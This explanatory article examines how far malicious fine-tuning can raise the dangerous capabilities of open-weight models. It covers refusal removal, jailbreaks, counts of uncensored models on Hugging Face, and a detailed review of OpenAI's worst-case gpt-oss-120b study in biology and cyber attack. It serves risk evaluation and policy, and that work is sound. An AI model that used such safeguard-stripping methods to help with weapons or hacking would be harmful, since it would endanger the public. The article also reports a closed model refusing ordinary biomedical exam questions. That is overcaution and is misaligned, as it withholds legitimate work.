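# How Model Size Limits What Malicious Fine-Tuning of Open-Weight AI Models Can Reach

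## What is a capability ceiling, and why does it matter for open-weight models?

An AI model's capability ceiling is the highest capability that anyone can reach by starting from a given saved version of it, with a stated budget, data and tools. The idea matters most for open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse requests for help with weapons or computer attacks, but anyone who has the parameters can train those refusals away and then train the model further in the dangerous field itself. Training of this kind, meant to make a model as useful as possible for serious harm, is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). How far it can go depends on the starting model. That model's size is the most obvious factor that might set the limit, but not the only one.

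Open-weight models have also become nearly as capable as closed ones, which outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a host. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

### Weights, checkpoints and training

A language model is a large mathematical function that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly each unit of the function affects the next. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point during training, and a starting checkpoint is the one from which someone begins further training.

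OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in total, in a file that fits on a single high-end chip. Only 5.1 billion of them are active for any one token, because each layer contains 128 blocks of parameters ("experts") and a routing step picks four. The model therefore has two sizes, total and active, and the total is more than twenty times the active size.

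Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, and it gradually learns facts, language and patterns of reasoning to become a base model. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or roughly 240 years on a single chip.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer training a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task without example answers to copy, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers use both methods to turn a base model into a usable assistant, and they usually teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

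Anyone who downloads the finished checkpoint gets the results of its pretraining for free. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. If that is right, an attacker with a modest budget relies mostly on knowledge the model gained from the pretraining its original developer paid for.

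### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a host controls, so the company can screen inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, close accounts, and withdraw the model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it.

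Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, notes that customers can override guardrails this way too. However, the company hosting the model can still inspect the training data and shut the altered model off.

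Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose not to run the filter that the developer ships with them, because the filter is a separate program. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, so it remains after the download, but further training can remove it.

Testing only the released version of an open-weight model understates what the model can do. If it refuses a dangerous question, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered or what skill further training might add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore states that a worst-case assessment has to analyse the harms possible under malicious fine-tuning.

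Few developers report adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, for which anyone had done so. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

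### Four versions to keep apart

Published results are easy to misread because a single model name can stand for several different things.

- The model as released, with whatever refusals its developer trained into it.
- The model with refusals removed. Its knowledge and skill come from the original training, and the change aims only at getting it to comply.
- The model with domain training added, meaning further training that aims to raise skill in one field, such as biology or cyber attack. Testers usually remove refusals as well, since a skilled model that declines to help is of little use to an attacker.
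- A closed helpful-only model. This is a version of a closed model that complies with requests because its developer trained it without refusals or trained them away. Developers make such versions for testing, and the public normally cannot use them.

Comparing the released model with the same model without its safeguards measures the safety gap, which is the difference in usable dangerous capability between the two. Tse and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, say this gap widens with model scale. Comparing the refusal-removed model with the domain-trained one shows what the extra training added.

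Using a helpful-only version of the closed model makes the comparison fair. Suppose an altered open-weight model answers 50 percent of a set of hazardous questions correctly, and the public version of a closed model answers 10 percent. The closed model may know far more but refuse most of the questions. Only a comparison of two models that both comply can show which is more capable.

### The ceiling, and why a test can only approach it from below

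A capability ceiling means little unless it is tied to a particular kind of actor and their budget. With unlimited money and data, someone could use the downloaded weights as the first step towards training a much better model, so the ceiling would mainly reflect their resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, who run models as they find them; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams able to fine-tune a whole model; and well-resourced actors with expertise, private data and computing comparable to the model developer's. Each has a different ceiling for the same checkpoint, but an ordinary user can exceed theirs by downloading a model that a professional team has altered and published.

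The definition can be put in symbols. Let M be the starting checkpoint and R the resources available (budget, data, tools). Let A(R) be the set of every alteration that R allows, including the choice of tools around the model and the option of changing nothing, and let s(M, a) be the score that M reaches on some test after alteration a. The ceiling is then

C(M, R) = the maximum of s(M, a) over all a in A(R).

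A tester tries a handful of alterations, a₁ to aₖ, all of them within R. The best result among them cannot exceed the best result in the whole set:

max { s(M, a₁), …, s(M, aₖ) } ≤ C(M, R).

If three methods give scores of 31, 38 and 44 percent, the ceiling is at least 44 percent. A fourth method that scores 40 percent would leave this lower bound unchanged, but one that scores 52 percent would raise it to 52. Even many low scores don't show that the ceiling is no higher than the bound, unless the tester has a separate reason to think that no better method exists.

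*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, as an open problem. Testers aim to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but there is always another way to improve the score, so they have no clear point at which to stop. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) lists gains that ordinary fine-tuning tests leave out: those from giving the model tools, from software that lets it act in many steps, and from very large training runs that teach it new abilities.

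The inequality holds only if the tester stays within R. A laboratory that uses better methods and more computing power than the attacker it has in mind may well exceed that attacker's ceiling. The inequality also applies to true scores, and the highest of several noisy measurements on a short test tends to overstate the true score.

Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. Strictly, it gives a higher lower bound. A charitable reading is that a tester much stronger than any plausible attacker has probably found most of the capabilities tampering could reach, so the result serves as a rough upper estimate. That may often be a sensible judgement, but it depends on assumptions about attackers and about methods not yet invented, which no test score can establish.

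### Thresholds and proxy tests

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer may pause deployment or further development when a model reaches a threshold, until sufficient mitigations are in place. OpenAI's policy, for example, has a "High" level for biological and chemical capability and another for cyber capability.

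An altered model's score is only a lower bound on the capability ceiling, so a sound measurement above a threshold shows that the ceiling exceeds it, but a score below the threshold doesn't rule that out. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed the threshold at a lower as-released score, because most of the safeguards a closed developer would introduce at that point don't exist once the weights are public.

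One answer to both problems is a margin of safety. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) compares this to fasteners on critical structures, for which engineers may require a safety factor of four or more. The analogy is limited because engineers can load bolts until they break, but nobody ever observes a model's ceiling.

Testers usually rely on proxy benchmarks, which test harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills as the harmful act, rather than measuring the act itself. One that OpenAI uses has 108 questions about common laboratory protocols. Each question contains a deliberate error and describes the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. For comparison, OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, whose median score was 42 percent. Such a test measures ability, which is different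 from the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model can score high on ability and low on compliance, or the reverse.

Proxies introduce an error in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A test may understate the best score a checkpoint can reach, while the score itself overstates how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-deployment results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real tasks.

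### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference in risk relative to a baseline. For an open-weight release, marginal risk is the risk added to what existing models and sources already allow. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. OpenAI asked both kinds of question about gpt-oss-120b: whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

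It is fair to ask how much risk releasing a model adds, because withholding it protects few people if an equally capable one is already free to download. The answer can depend on whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or the best model already available.

In an invented example, people using web search without AI score 30 percent on a proxy benchmark, and the capability threshold is 60 percent. Developers agree that a release is acceptable if its maliciously fine-tuned version scores less than 10 points above the best altered model already in circulation. They then release five models.

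| Release | Best score after malicious fine-tuning | Gain over the previous best | Gain over web search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 7 points | 7 points |
| B | 44% | 7 points | 14 points |
| C | 51% | 7 points | 21 points |
| D | 58% | 7 points | 28 points |
| E | 65% | 7 points | 35 points |

Every release satisfies the rule, but the fifth crosses the threshold. If the developers had applied the same 10-point limit to the web-search baseline, they would have stopped at release B. The measured ceilings are also lower bounds, so if the true ceilings are five points higher, release D had already crossed the threshold.

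*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the field without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to make an open-weight release depend on comparison with earlier ones. Open weights make the drift harder to undo. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but release A stays in circulation for good, so the baseline can only go up.

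The units used for marginal figures can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, and points out that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. Benchmark points can mislead in a similar way, because a seven-point gain may change nothing an attacker can do if the score rises from 30 to 37, but may get the attacker past the one step where attempts used to fail if it rises from 58 to 65.

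## What does removing refusals change, and what does it leave as it was?

Removing a model's refusals has little effect on the knowledge stored in it, because refusal training mostly changes when the model answers. Removing them from a weak model produces a weak model that answers nearly everything.

### What the model knew all along

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately, before and after removing refusals, in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. To measure willingness, they asked roughly 1,100 open-ended harmful questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attack, and counted how often each model complied. To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions.

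Most of the Llama models, as released, complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful biology questions, while the altered versions complied with up to 95 percent. Scores on the biology part of WMDP hardly changed.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two unaltered models of about 8 billion parameters each on WMDP questions, once with the four answer options and once without them, so that the model had to write its own answer. The models refused a good share of the open questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Given the options, they correctly answered the questions they had refused in open form about as often as the ones they had never refused, so on this test the refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge. However, picking the right option out of four is easier than writing an answer someone could use, and random guessing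 gets a quarter of the questions right.

All this applies to safeguards that work by refusal. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, an approach that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines. Where filtering works, the model learns less dangerous knowledge, so removing its refusals exposes less.

### Compliance times correctness

A model is useful to an attacker on a given request only if it complies and its answer is correct. The probability of both is

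P(useful) = P(complies) × P(correct | complies),

where the second factor is the probability that the answer is correct, given that the model complies. Refusal removal acts on the first factor. Domain training is an attempt to raise the second.

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 harmful requests to several models. All the figures here are invented.

| Model | Complies | Correct when it complies | Useful answers per 1,000 requests |
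|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model as released | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Refusals removed, no loss of quality | 95% | 60% | 570 |
| Refusals removed, slight loss of quality | 95% | 56% | 532 |
| Perfect refusal removal, no loss of quality | 100% | 60% | 600 |
| Stronger closed model, helpful-only version | 100% | 80% | 800 |

The number of useful answers rises nineteenfold from the first row to the second, although the model has learned nothing. The third row includes some loss of accuracy, since fine-tuning can make a model's answers worse in general. As a result, the attacker loses 38 of the 570 useful answers. Accuracy would have to fall from 60 percent to about 3 percent for the altered model to give the attacker no more useful answers than the released model does.

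The second factor can also fall when the model has lost no knowledge. A released model may answer only the mildest requests, and those may also be the easiest. Once it answers everything, the average includes the hard requests, which lower it.

The fourth row shows the most that removing refusals can achieve. The model there always complies and has lost no skill, so it is in effect its own helpful-only version. It gives 600 useful answers, 200 fewer than the stronger closed model. Getting more than 600 requires raising the second factor, for example with better tools, repeated tries or domain training, which is why OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss went beyond removing refusals.

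The shortfall grows when a project needs several correct answers in a row. If it needs five and errors are independent, the open model in the example gets all five right about 8 percent of the time and the closed one about 33 percent. Real users notice some errors and ask again, so the true gap over a whole project may be smaller, though it can still be large.

Dombrowski and colleagues use the same product, compliance rate times WMDP score, to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. They describe it as only a proxy, because they measure compliance on harmful questions and accuracy on mostly harmless ones. If a model is less accurate on the harmful questions, the product is too high. The multiple-choice format also inflates it, because a model that knew nothing and complied with 95 percent of requests would still score about 24 percent by guessing at random.

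### Why a low refusal count can mislead

A near-zero refusal rate is evidence about the first factor only. The model may still give a vague answer, stray from the question, or be confidently wrong. Early tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) often ignored this. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. It proposed questions with checkable answers and a scoring method that gives full marks only for specific information that fully answers the question.

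Answers to dangerous questions are difficult to check, and publishing an answer key would also be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Bypassing those refusals often made the models less accurate. The methods were mostly attacks on a model's guardrails rather than lasting changes made by someone who wants the model to work well, so altered open-weight models may not lose the same amount of accuracy. Testers still have to measure accuracy after removing refusals rather than assume it is unchanged.

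Evaluators now often grade a reply on more than one scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, the grader first records whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and again for specificity. The lowest correctness mark means a person relying on the answer would almost certainly fail. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, grades replies to sensitive biology questions for compliance and detail, but "not accuracy". A high score therefore shows that GLM-5.2 gives full answers but not whether they are right. CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

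The opposite mistake is to read a refusal as inability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports on a closed model that refused questions in five of eight sets of biomedical problems, at rates from 8.0 to 99.4 percent. It refused some ordinary exam questions and some questions about diagnosing rare diseases. If a tester marks every refusal as wrong, a model that refuses 99.4 percent of a set cannot score above 0.6 percent, however capable it is. Excluding the refused questions doesn't solve the problem, because the refusals clustered in particular subjects, so the remaining questions are not a fair sample.

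It is better to remove refusals before measuring ability. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models without outer safeguards such as filters. These models and GLM-5.2 still had the refusals trained into them, so their scores may be a little low. For their multiple-choice questions, Dombrowski and colleagues recorded the option the model rated most probable instead of the text it would have written, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused.

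Compliance also depends on whether a request looks malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an overtly malicious purpose. On tasks like those, the model already complies almost every time, so removing refusals would add almost nothing. An attacker who can phrase the work as ordinary engineering may not need an altered model.

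*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed. In a separate set, the model developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. The two figures can't be multiplied because the tasks differ, but a model can evidently comply every time and still fail at most of the difficult work. Twelve percent may be enough for a patient attacker, who can run the code, see whether it works and try again. Errors in advice about a laboratory procedure take longer and cost more to discover, so a low success rate probably gives more protection in biology than against cyber attacks.

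### How common altered models had become in 2026

Abliteration is a common name for one kind of refusal removal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a comparison from November 2026, Young found that whether newer models were harder to alter than their predecessors varied from one pair of models to the next.

Few people need to remove refusals themselves, because others publish the altered models. Most counts of these models come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. NPR's report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News in 2026, found more than 6,000 models there that had been altered in one popular way, up from about 600 in 2024. The Financial Times article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times in 2026, reported more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads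 in total. Both Financial Times figures are claims by the developer of a single removal tool, and they cover only models made with it.

Counts of uncensored models depend heavily on how each team searched and what it included. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 entries on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of existing ones, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. An AI model sorted the entries, so some are probably in the wrong group. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had counted 11,598 uncensored models on the site the year before.

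The number of originals is the better measure of how many distinct models have lost their refusals. The copies matter because compression lets people run them on ordinary computers. 10a Labs estimates that people made about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that.

In the same survey, 41 percent of the entries were small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which fit on a laptop or a home graphics card. A count of altered models is therefore weak evidence about the most capable ones, for which the second factor is likely to be highest.

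Download figures are even harder to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts the downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models at more than 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. The altered models' 13 million would be less than half of one percent of that, though the two figures cover different periods and sets of models. Averages are also misleading, because a small number of popular models account for much of the total. The uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, yet only about 8 percent of them had passed 10,000.

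Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, including requests that only check a file's details without fetching it. One developer whose software contacts the site every day can add hundreds of downloads a year. The count can also far understate use, because someone may download a model once and offer it to thousands of people through an app, or share copies on other sites. Once a copy is running on a private machine, neither Hugging Face nor the original developer can see what anyone asks it.

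The software people build around altered models gives some evidence of what the models are used for or meant to do. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for things like hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. These labels describe what an application is for, not whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

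The evidence of misuse in WXXI News is anecdotal. Its examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. The article also mentions security researchers who use such models and says that police may use them to simulate attacks. A download count doesn't distinguish between these users or show whether the answers they got were any good.

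## What did the fullest published worst-case test find?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, along with a study in which its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that the altered model refused almost nothing, did better on several biology tests and barely improved at hacking. On most tests it scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both fields.

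### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning systems, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further.

That is a generous budget. At an assumed 2 dollars per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about 4.2 million dollars, also a seven-figure sum. So an attacker at the upper end of the range could pay for that much chip time, but would still lack the expertise, as well as the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run.

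OpenAI's staff played the attacker, using the company's most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods. They noted that some of the specialist data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. In these respects, the test probably went beyond what most real attackers could do. They did not expect dramatic changes, because OpenAI had already trained the model heavily with reinforcement learning before release, but they did expect narrower gains in the fields they targeted.

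The training had two parts. One removed refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The other, domain training, produced a biology version, trained with a web browser and specialist material, and a cyber version, trained to solve hacking puzzles. The researchers left out the third danger OpenAI's policy tracks, AI systems that speed up AI research, because they judged the model to be far from High there and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

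All these experiments used a version of gpt-oss-120b from shortly before the end of its training. The scores in the model card come from the version OpenAI released, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

### The models and people it was up against

For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the closed model o3. In biology, they tested a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

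Much of the study relies on the argument that, since OpenAI had placed o3 below High, a model that scores lower than o3 on everything is presumably below High as well. But OpenAI had a more worrying model at the time, ChatGPT Agent from July 2025, which it was already treating as High in biology.

The biology tests also came with scores from human experts, though "expert" means different things on different tests. On Tacit Knowledge, a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory know-how, the expert baseline is 80 percent, which is the score a group of experts gets when the group's most common answer to each question is counted. An individual expert at the 80th percentile gets 63 percent, according to OpenAI's model card. Every model in the card's comparison scored above 63 percent and none scored above 80, so whether the models beat the experts depends on which score is the baseline.

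The 54 percent expert score on ProtocolQA, the 108-question test of laboratory protocols, is similarly ambiguous. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus.

### Biology

OpenAI cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0 percent while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then ran four tests on the fully tuned biology version.

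| Test | What the model has to do | Expert mark | Tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the three open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80%, not reached | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, not reached | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
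| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20%, passed | Behind | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4%, not reached | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |

The one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge is too small to be strong evidence. Some of the study's error margins are several points wide, and in OpenAI's model card o3 leads on that test too. The two sources may disagree because they used slightly different versions of gpt-oss-120b.

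OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, so the models can't have memorised them. Twelve experts with doctorates answered one question per procedure, and the 36.4 percent mark is the 80th percentile of their scores. Such a low score among specialists suggests that the questions are very hard, or that the skill is specific to procedures a person has carried out. The mark is also imprecise because only twelve people took the test.

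The model was weakest at working out why an experiment had failed. The researchers noticed this early and added training material aimed at it, but the model still fell short of the experts on both troubleshooting tests. It also cannot read images, which OpenAI notes limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing what has happened.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four further tests. They covered knowledge of particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the tuned gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

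The lead over DeepSeek is suggestive rather than firm. The virology test had 101 questions, and if a model gets half of them right, chance in the choice of questions gives a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 101) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 points. Averaging over four tests shrinks the error, but 3 points could still be mostly noise. The opponent was also a stand-in. The researchers used Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial search product, because its maker had implied that it ran on DeepSeek R1.

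SecureBio's wider assessment included long design problems, multi-step tasks with tools, and manual questioning. According to OpenAI's summary, tuned gpt-oss-120b generally performed better than an untuned DeepSeek R1-0528, but worse than the o3 models in overall reliability and depth. So the tie with o3 on short questions apparently did not extend to longer work, which is closer to what an attacker would need.

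### How much of the gain was skill?

The fully tuned model complies with requests that the released model refuses, and it has also practised searching the web and learned from specialist biology material. Comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these changes, so OpenAI also tested a version with only its refusals removed.

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Once it complied, its score rose past the expert mark during training. The rise from zero therefore doesn't show how much biology the model learned.

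The other three tests consist mostly of harmless questions, which the released model answered readily. OpenAI checked that it never refused on ProtocolQA. Gains on these tests therefore had to come from browsing or better biology skills. The gains were modest, and on most tests some other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss-120b.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to refusal removal and the browsing tool, which implies that the specialist training contributed less. If that is right, an attacker with far less than a million dollars might get much of the gain OpenAI measured, since refusal removal is cheap and a search tool is a common addition. But part of the browsing gain may depend on the extra practice OpenAI gave the model, so such an attacker might not get all of it.

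The researchers also asked the model each multiple-choice question many times and took its most common answer, but this didn't raise its scores. Voting corrects random errors, such as when a model picks the right option only 60 percent of the time. It can't help when the model picks a wrong option most often, because that option wins the vote. The result suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were consistent rather than random.

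A gap in knowledge would fit that pattern. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, although a comparison with its closed model o4-mini suggested that the halving made little difference to the scores.

### Cyber attack

Most of the cyber testing used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI took the challenges from public competitions and sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels. It trained the cyber version of the model on the easier levels and kept the professional challenges for the final test. It counted a challenge as solved if the model solved it at least once in 12 tries (pass@12).

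Training raised the professional score slightly, but the result was within the error margins of the original model's score. In OpenAI's model card, the tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The researchers also built five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The model had to work out a route through several machines and link the steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0 percent without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes with hints, but according to OpenAI's model card, no model solved any of the networks even with them.

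OpenAI had no human scores for the cyber tests, but expected that a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the challenges. It treats a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but does not treat a good score as proof that the model has reached High.

A row of zeros has its own weakness, which is that it can't rank the models. If an attack needs eight steps and one model fails at the second while another fails at the seventh, both get zero. Zero is also an estimate from a limited number of tries. OpenAI reports 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 on each network, the highest true success rate p that would still produce 30 failures in a row 5 percent of the time satisfies

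(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 9.5 percent.

An attacker with that success rate and 12 independent tries would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. If the five networks were equally hard, pooling all 150 tries would lower the limit to about 2 percent. The zeros are good evidence that these models could not succeed reliably, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker would never succeed.

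Training helped so little because the two things that had raised the biology scores, removing refusals and adding web browsing, contributed almost nothing here. The released gpt-oss-120b never refused on these cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

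The authors found that few of the model's failures were specific to computer security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored parts of the hints, gave up on promising approaches, or guessed at an answer too early. These are failures of general agent skill, the ability to complete long tasks using tools. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in that skill before release, which the authors think is why further training on hacking puzzles added so little.

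If their explanation is right, an attacker would gain more by waiting for a developer to publish a generally better agent than by training an existing one on security problems. The study doesn't test this directly, because it trained only one model and used only puzzles. An attacker with a large collection of realistic, multi-step attacks to train on might do better.

The researchers tried several other ways of raising the score, including training the model on a stronger model's solutions and having it choose each next step from several candidates. None of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model level with o3. Giving it more attempts raised the share of challenges it solved, but slowly. It would need an estimated 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges.

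### An uneven comparison

OpenAI put a great deal of work into gpt-oss-120b but almost none into its open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The rivals received no malicious fine-tuning, and in OpenAI's own biology tests they also had no web browser. When they refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling. OpenAI acknowledges that the results understate what these models could do in a worst case.

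This affects two conclusions in opposite ways. Let g* be the score of the tuned gpt-oss-120b, r the score of a rival as tested, and r* the score the rival would reach after similar tuning. An attacker can always leave the rival as it is, so r* is at least as high as r. It follows that

g* − r* ≤ g* − r.

OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with rivals that had not been fine-tuned in the same way, so the lead it measured is, apart from noise, larger than the lead over rivals given the same treatment. That supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best altered open model of the time may have been a fine-tuned rival, and the study didn't test any, so it leaves open whether a tuned Kimi K2 or Qwen3 would have matched or passed o3.

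The imbalance is smaller for o3, which had its refusals removed and had access to a browser. But OpenAI describes no specialist biology training for o3 comparable to what gpt-oss-120b received. Even with that training, gpt-oss-120b trailed o3 on three of the four internal tests, so the gap between the two starting models was probably larger than the gap in their scores.

One result counts against the claim of minimal marginal risk. On TroubleshootingBench, both the released and the tuned gpt-oss-120b beat all three open rivals by more than chance would explain. The paper treats this as one test among several, which is reasonable, but troubleshooting is also where it found models furthest behind experts. If a lack of troubleshooting skill is holding an attacker back, a small gain in that skill might matter more than a larger gain in answering written questions.

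The baseline also changed during the work. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. OpenAI cited both as confirmation that gpt-oss-120b didn't significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had already finished its analysis and never tested either model. Within weeks, a release that might have looked like a modest advance had become ordinary, although its capabilities had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could cause a gradual drift towards High.

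The summary of results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* changed a little between versions. In 2025, it said that the findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR said instead that the findings had led the researchers to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This is a claim about harm, which test scores support less directly than they support a claim about capability.

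The experiments did not include gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The researchers chose the larger model because it was more capable. The smaller one would probably have done worse after the same training, but the study did not measure this, so it cannot show how quickly the capability reachable through fine-tuning falls as models shrink. The missing measurement matters because many more people could run gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI says can work with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

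### Where the test may have fallen short of the ceiling

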